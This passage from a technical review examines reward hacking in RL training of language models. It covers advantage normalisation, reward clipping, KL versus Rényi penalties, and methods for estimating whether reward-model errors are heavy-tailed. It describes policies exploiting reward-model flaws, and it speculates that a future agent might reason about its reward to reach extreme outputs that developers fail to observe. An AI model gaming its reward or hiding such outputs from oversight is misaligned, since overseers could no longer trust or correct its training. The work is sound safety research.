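*MC-GRPO* (2026) addresses a related problem by subtracting the group's median instead of its mean, which helped most with groups of two responses. But Li and colleagues prove that a robust centre such as the median is not enough if the rewards stay uncompressed, because either the extreme response gains unlimited influence or the differences among the other responses vanish.

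Some variants restore the influence of large rewards. Dr. GRPO, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes, subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. When rewards come from a noisy learned model and all responses to a prompt have nearly the same score, dividing magnifies meaningless differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results in such settings. With a Pareto error, however, removing it lets a single enormous reward have its full effect on the update.

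Even then, sampling an extreme output once may teach the model little. Li and colleagues build on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how far each update can change the probability of a whole response. With their limits, training stops raising the probability of a good 256-token response once the response is about 11% more likely than when the model sampled it. Making a response 100,000 times as likely would then take more than 100 rounds of sampling, and the response would have to appear again in each round unless training on similar responses also raised its probability.

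### Clipping and shaping the reward

Developers can also bound the reward directly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this with PPO and the language model Gemma2-2B. After one pass through the data, an AI judge compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of trained-model responses the judge preferred, adjusted for length. A score of 50 means no change.

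| Treatment of the reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Apply a sigmoid to the difference from a reference response's reward | 70.8 |

Clipping probably failed here because its limits moved with the running mean of the rewards. As the policy's scores rose, the limits rose too, so the model could keep gaining from higher scores. When Fu and colleagues used a fixed ceiling instead, lowering it reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, so the KL penalty helped in this setting.

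These collapses occurred with ordinary reward models with no added heavy-tailed error, so they are poor evidence of a Pareto tail, as is the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. A large reward also does not always lead the optimiser to a policy with a high proxy score. When the larger Gemma2-9B was trained on the unshaped reward, it first hacked the reward model, then training broke down and both the proxy reward and the win rate collapsed.

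Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to their effect on the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Large rewards can destabilise the critic. GRPO has no critic, and bounded rewards helped it less, though this may also be because its normalisation already limits the influence of each reward.

### Comparing KL and Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a Rényi penalty prevents the failure in GRPO training. They trained a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 1,500 steps on scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. To make the training reward heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Every 10 steps, they evaluated the trained model on 128 held-out prompts with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

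With the KL penalty and powers above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Rényi penalties limit the policy more reliably when rewards are heavy-tailed.

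The experiment shows over-optimisation, but it is not a clean test of the theorem. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, their eighth powers have a sub-Weibull tail with θ = 1/4, which is heavy but lighter than any Pareto tail. Raising scores to the eighth power also changes how training treats ordinary responses. For example, scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 become 0.004, 1, 26 and 256. Under GRPO's standard normalisation, their advantages change from −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 to −0.66, −0.65, −0.42 and 1.72. Training then concentrates on the best response in each group of four and barely distinguishes the two worst. This could encourage the policy to exploit the reward model even if no score were extreme.

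The comparison also doesn't separate the order of the penalty from its strength, because Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and higher-order penalties are stronger at the same β. For a shifted Gaussian, the order-10 divergence is ten times the KL divergence. A KL penalty with a larger β might therefore have prevented some of the collapses too. Isolating the effect of the order would require tuning β separately for each divergence and comparing the best results.

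In a second set of runs, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the rewards. Training remained stable, but they tested only Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, so these runs don't show how a KL penalty would compare. The noise also averages zero, so it doesn't change any response's average reward. It makes the gradient harder to estimate, but it doesn't create the responses with high average reward that the theorem requires.

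Zhang and colleagues also studied extreme scores caused by a reward model's own flaws rather than by an artificial transformation. They trained a policy to exploit those flaws and checked the results with a separate reward model. With a KL penalty, the exploited model's score kept rising while the separate model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then level off. This is more realistic evidence that a KL penalty can fail to contain exploitation, although the caveat about the penalty's strength applies here too.

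In every run with a KL penalty where quality fell, it fell as the divergence grew. None of these runs produced a policy that almost always copied the base policy and got its high average reward from a few enormous rewards.

### Would developers notice the extreme rewards?

When Kwa first published the argument in 2024, he wrote that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by observing its actions. A reader objected that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn the policy, and that if their rewards were large enough to change the policy despite their rarity, developers could easily catch them as outliers. Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

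The objection is strong for the training methods described here. The algorithm needs a numerical reward for every output it learns from, so a developer can record the largest reward in each batch with almost no extra work. In the PPO experiment, a proxy reward above 10^9 would have been obvious long before anyone read the responses. But the check has to use raw rewards, because in a GRPO group of 16 the advantage of an extreme response never exceeds 3.87.

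As an exception, the reader allowed that a model might adopt the goal of maximising its reward signal, work out how the reward function behaves, and produce an extreme output without having produced one in training. The reader considered this a much more specific and speculative story.

Kwa replied that he was mainly concerned about future forms of reinforcement learning. Better optimisation might produce models that pursue reward even in situations they never encountered in training, and the process might be too opaque for people to observe the outliers. For instance, an agent might simulate situations internally without ever acting them out. Such an agent could find an extreme output by reasoning about the reward, so it would not have to keep sampling until one appeared by chance. Kwa added that he had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

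## Do real reward models have Pareto-tailed errors?

Real reward models probably don't have Pareto-tailed errors on ordinary outputs, as far as anyone has measured. Researchers have examined several open reward models since 2024, and the scores mostly look light-tailed. But no single test used more than about 30,000 outputs, and the policies in the theorem rely on outputs much rarer than one in 30,000. The tests also leave out rewards based on real-world outcomes such as profit, which are the most likely to have heavy tails.

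### Estimating a tail index

If the reward U has a Pareto tail of index a, then above any high threshold t the quantity log(U/t) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The Hill estimator is based on this fact. Sort the observed rewards from the largest, U_(1), downwards, and decide how many of the largest to use. If that number is k, the next reward, U_(k+1), serves as the threshold, and the estimate â is given by

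1/â = (1/k) × (the sum of log(U_(i)/U_(k+1)) for i from 1 to k).

Suppose the six largest rewards in a sample are 12, 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4. With k = 5, the threshold is 4, and the logarithms of the five larger rewards divided by the threshold are 1.10, 0.69, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.12. Their average is 0.51, so the estimated index â is the reciprocal, about 2.0. The standard error is roughly â/√k, or 0.9, so an estimate from only five values is very imprecise.

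The estimate also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in the example changes the estimate from 2.0 to 5.3, although a shift doesn't change the true tail index. This matters for reward models trained on comparisons between answers, whose zero point is arbitrary because they learn only differences in score.

The formula returns a number even when there is no power law. For an exponential reward with mean 1, 1/â is about 0.18 for the top 1% of values and 0.13 for the top 0.1%. For a standard Gaussian, the figures are 0.13 and 0.08. Analysts therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and check whether, as the threshold rises, it settles at a positive level or keeps falling.

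A quantile plot is another check. It plots the sorted rewards against the values expected from a reference distribution, and the points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. If the reference is exponential, the points curve downwards for a Gaussian tail and upwards, ever more steeply, for a power-law tail.

A third method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which rewards exceed a threshold. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a power law, zero for exponential and Gaussian tails, and negative for many distributions with a maximum. Unlike the Hill estimate, the fitted value of ξ doesn't depend on where zero is on the reward scale.

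### False signs of a heavy tail

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily these methods give misleading results. Zhou had four open language models complete 30,000 prompts each, scored the completions with a toxicity classifier, and fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the highest scores.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts had only 100 scores above the threshold. Adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two samples takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold in each, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. A Pareto tail of index 10 differs from an exponential tail by only 0.1 in ξ, and a KL penalty fails to limit the reward at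 index 10.

The classifier's scores are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, but the estimates of ξ for the top 5% ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean tail indices of about 1. When Zhou converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)) and used the top 1%, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou attributes the high estimates to the upper limit on the scores, but an upper limit alone pushes ξ below zero. A more likely cause is that small probabilities are almost exactly the exponential of the converted score, and exponentiating an exponential tail produces a power law. Because a reward can look heavy-tailed on one scale and light-tailed on another, an analyst should measure it on the scale that training uses.

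Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can also produce a spurious difference. When Zhou compared the models in pairs at five thresholds, one pair seemed to have clearly different tails at the top 3%, but not at the other four thresholds. For a second kind of score, based on how low a probability another language model assigned to the text, the generalized Pareto distribution fitted badly at every threshold tested, so ξ had no clear meaning.

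### Beyond the largest value in the sample

Even a perfect estimate describes only the range the sample covers. An event that never occurs in 30,000 independent draws could still have a probability as high as 1 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. For a Pareto error of index 2, the policy that gained 10 in proxy reward at 0.01 nats relied on outputs with a base probability of about 1 in 20 million.

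Suppose a reward is Gaussian except for one output in 10 million, whose reward follows a Pareto distribution of index 2. A sample of 30,000 has a 99.7% chance of containing none of these outputs, and every test would then indicate a light tail. Yet the reward is heavy-tailed, and a policy can still raise its mean reward by 10 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The threshold it needs rises only from about 4,500 to about 13,000, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the base probability. Measurements of ordinary outputs can therefore make a Pareto tail less plausible but can't rule one out.

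### Measuring the reward in place of the error

Nobody can measure the error X without observing the true utility V, so Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward U instead. They treat a light-tailed U as a strong indication that X is light-tailed too. U is also the right quantity to measure for one half of the theorem, because its tail alone determines whether a KL budget limits the proxy reward.

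However, the tail of U can mislead in both directions about the tail of the error. An accurate record of a trader's profits is heavy-tailed because V is, even though it contains no error. Conversely, suppose a reward model rates financial advice from 0 to 10 for clarity, and the advice occasionally causes losses with a Pareto tail. The error is then heavy-tailed although the reward never exceeds 10. Kwa and colleagues expect such cases to be unusual, but they arise whenever a bounded score is applied to something that can cause enormous losses. The danger in this example is that V falls, which a small KL divergence does not prevent because V has a heavy lower tail.

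The outputs also have to be sampled from the base policy for a given prompt. The theorem concerns the rewards of those outputs, and the same reward model can have different tails for different prompts or policies.

### The measurements from 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Outputs scored | Distribution of the scores |
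|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Close to Gaussian |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Slightly skewed to the right, with a heavier tail than a Gaussian |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens long | Skewed to the left, otherwise close to Gaussian |

For the Llama outputs, the Hill estimate never stabilized and the exponential quantile plot bent downwards, both signs of a light tail. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail. One outlier in the quantile plot could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere.

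Kwa and colleagues don't say whether 0.20 is the index or its reciprocal, but it is presumably the reciprocal, since an index of 0.20 would make the average reward infinite. An index of 5 would be enough for the theorem. However, an exponential reward gives nearly the same estimate for its top 1%, so they are right that the figure is consistent with a light tail. Even a true power law with index 5 would have to hold up to very large rewards to matter. If its smallest value is 1, raising the average reward by 10 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats requires a reward threshold of about 34,000.

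They give more weight to the Llama outputs because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. Those outputs still differ from normal use, since each began with five random tokens instead of a user's prompt. A sample with so many different openings would also be unlikely to reveal a heavy tail that occurs for only a few prompts.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran the automated search whose best input had a reward of 2.2377. Using that input 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

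The reported increase in average reward is 0.0257, but the expression given for it, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. Adding 0.3329 instead of subtracting it gives 0.0257, so either the arithmetic is wrong or the base policy's average reward is −0.3329 and a minus sign is missing. The gain is negligible in both cases. If rewards were Gaussian, 13.35 nats of KL divergence could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations.

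For this one input to produce a gain of 10 at 0.01 nats, its reward would have to be about 1.3 million. The search therefore found no outputs like those the theorem requires. Kwa and colleagues caution that they searched only some of the possible inputs and that a stronger search might find higher rewards.

### Newer reward models

Later work on ordinary outputs also suggests that rewards are light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data, so they had to make their training rewards heavy-tailed artificially. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the rewards for a single prompt as Gaussian or as a mixture of Gaussians, and says its data support this.

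*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) tested the assumption on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much newer reward model than Starling, using a small Llama model's answers to questions from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In nine cases, a Gaussian curve matched the top 20% of scores even though the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks. These measurements are closer to the theorem's setting because each distribution comes from a single starting point. But most scores in the top 20% are only moderately high, so a good fit there is weak evidence about how one-in-a-million outputs score.

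On questions with checkable answers, V can be set to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error then differs from the reward by at most 1, so the two have the same kind of tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For one combination of benchmark and language model, the paper fitted the three families of distributions that can describe the maximum of a large sample, and concluded that they model real scores reasonably well. One of these families describes maxima of power-law data and another maxima of Gaussian data, so this conclusion doesn't show whether the tail is heavy.

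The same data show why a light tail is not enough for safety. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. If both are Gaussian, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

samples, where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w those for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 samples. Choosing the highest score then increasingly selects wrong answers, with no heavy tail involved.

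The heavy tails that Hsu and colleagues report are clusters of scores near a maximum of 1. To measure them, they apply the Hill formula to the distance from that maximum:

κ = (1/K) × (the sum of log((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i))) for i from 1 to K),

where r_(1) is the highest score and K is about the square root of the number of responses. In terms of the generalized Pareto distribution, ξ equals −κ, so the tails they call heaviest, those with the largest κ, are the furthest from a power law.

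With 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, they found that κ varied widely from prompt to prompt, so an estimate that pools all prompts can hide large differences between them. They also warn that estimates of κ are noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

Reward tails can change once a policy learns to exploit the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against the same Skywork model that had shown Gaussian tails on mathematics questions. Under a KL penalty, the rewards for the policy's outputs developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. Rényi penalties reduced this effect, with order 4 reducing it more than order 2.

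This is evidence that unusual outputs can receive unusually high scores, but not that the tail is Pareto. Zhang and colleagues compared the sample average of exp(λU) with its value for a standard Gaussian. That average is finite in every finite sample, and even a light-tailed distribution such as the exponential can make it grow faster than the Gaussian value. The rewards also came from the trained policy, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the base policy. Those rewards would be directly relevant if a developer used the exploited policy as the base for another round of training.

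### Which rewards are likely to have heavy tails?

Pass-or-fail rewards and ratings on a fixed scale are bounded, so they can't have a Pareto tail. Learned reward models also have an upper limit. Many compute the score as a weighted sum of the entries of a normalised vector, so a developer can calculate the limit from the weights.

A cap on reward limits the gain much only if the cap is low. Kwa wrote in 2024 that the highest rewards from two open reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, were below 100. Even if a reward followed a Pareto tail of index 2 up to a cap of 100, no policy within 0.01 nats of the base policy could raise the mean reward by more than 0.50.

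Kwa and colleagues expect future rewards to be different. They argue that errors in future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. Kwa considers this most likely in open-ended settings where the reward depends on real-world outcomes, and expects the error to have a heavier tail than true utility by default. He points out that reward hacking often produces very high scores, and that most measures work only because people notice when a measure stops tracking what matters and correct it. But he says errors might stay smaller than utility if the reward model is as capable as the policy and developers keep updating it.

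The evidence for this expectation is indirect. The main example is the stock-trading agent, but if its reward is its actual profit, the heavy tail is in the true utility V, and something else would have to give the error a Pareto tail.

A trading simulator could have a Pareto-tailed error. Suppose it ignores how the agent's own orders move prices, and this effect costs the agent an amount proportional to the square of the order size. If order sizes have a Pareto tail of index 6, the simulated profit also has an index of about 6, as long as returns have a lighter tail. But the error has an index of 3, because squaring a Pareto variable halves its index. An analyst who measured only the simulated profit would underestimate how heavy the error's tail is.

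The closest evidence on engagement comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommendation algorithm, where the gap between measured and actual satisfaction appeared heavy-tailed. None of the reward-model tests described here used profit, engagement or an unbounded task score, so the expectation that such rewards have heavy-tailed errors remains untested.

### What clipping loses

Clipping would remove the heavy upper tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can itself create an error when large values are real, as they are for the trading agent.

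Suppose one strategy earns 10 every day. Another earns 20 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 100,000 on the remaining day, so it loses about 80 a day on average. If the developer clips daily rewards to between −1,000 and 1,000, the second strategy appears to earn about 19 a day, so the agent chooses it.

In this example, capping only gains would avoid the mistake. The cap leaves losses at their full size, and it still restores the limit that a KL budget places on proxy reward, because that limit depends only on the upper tail. However, it makes the agent undervalue rare large gains. A strategy that loses 1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and earns 100,000 on the other day averages 99 a day, but with gains capped at 1,000 it appears to earn almost nothing.
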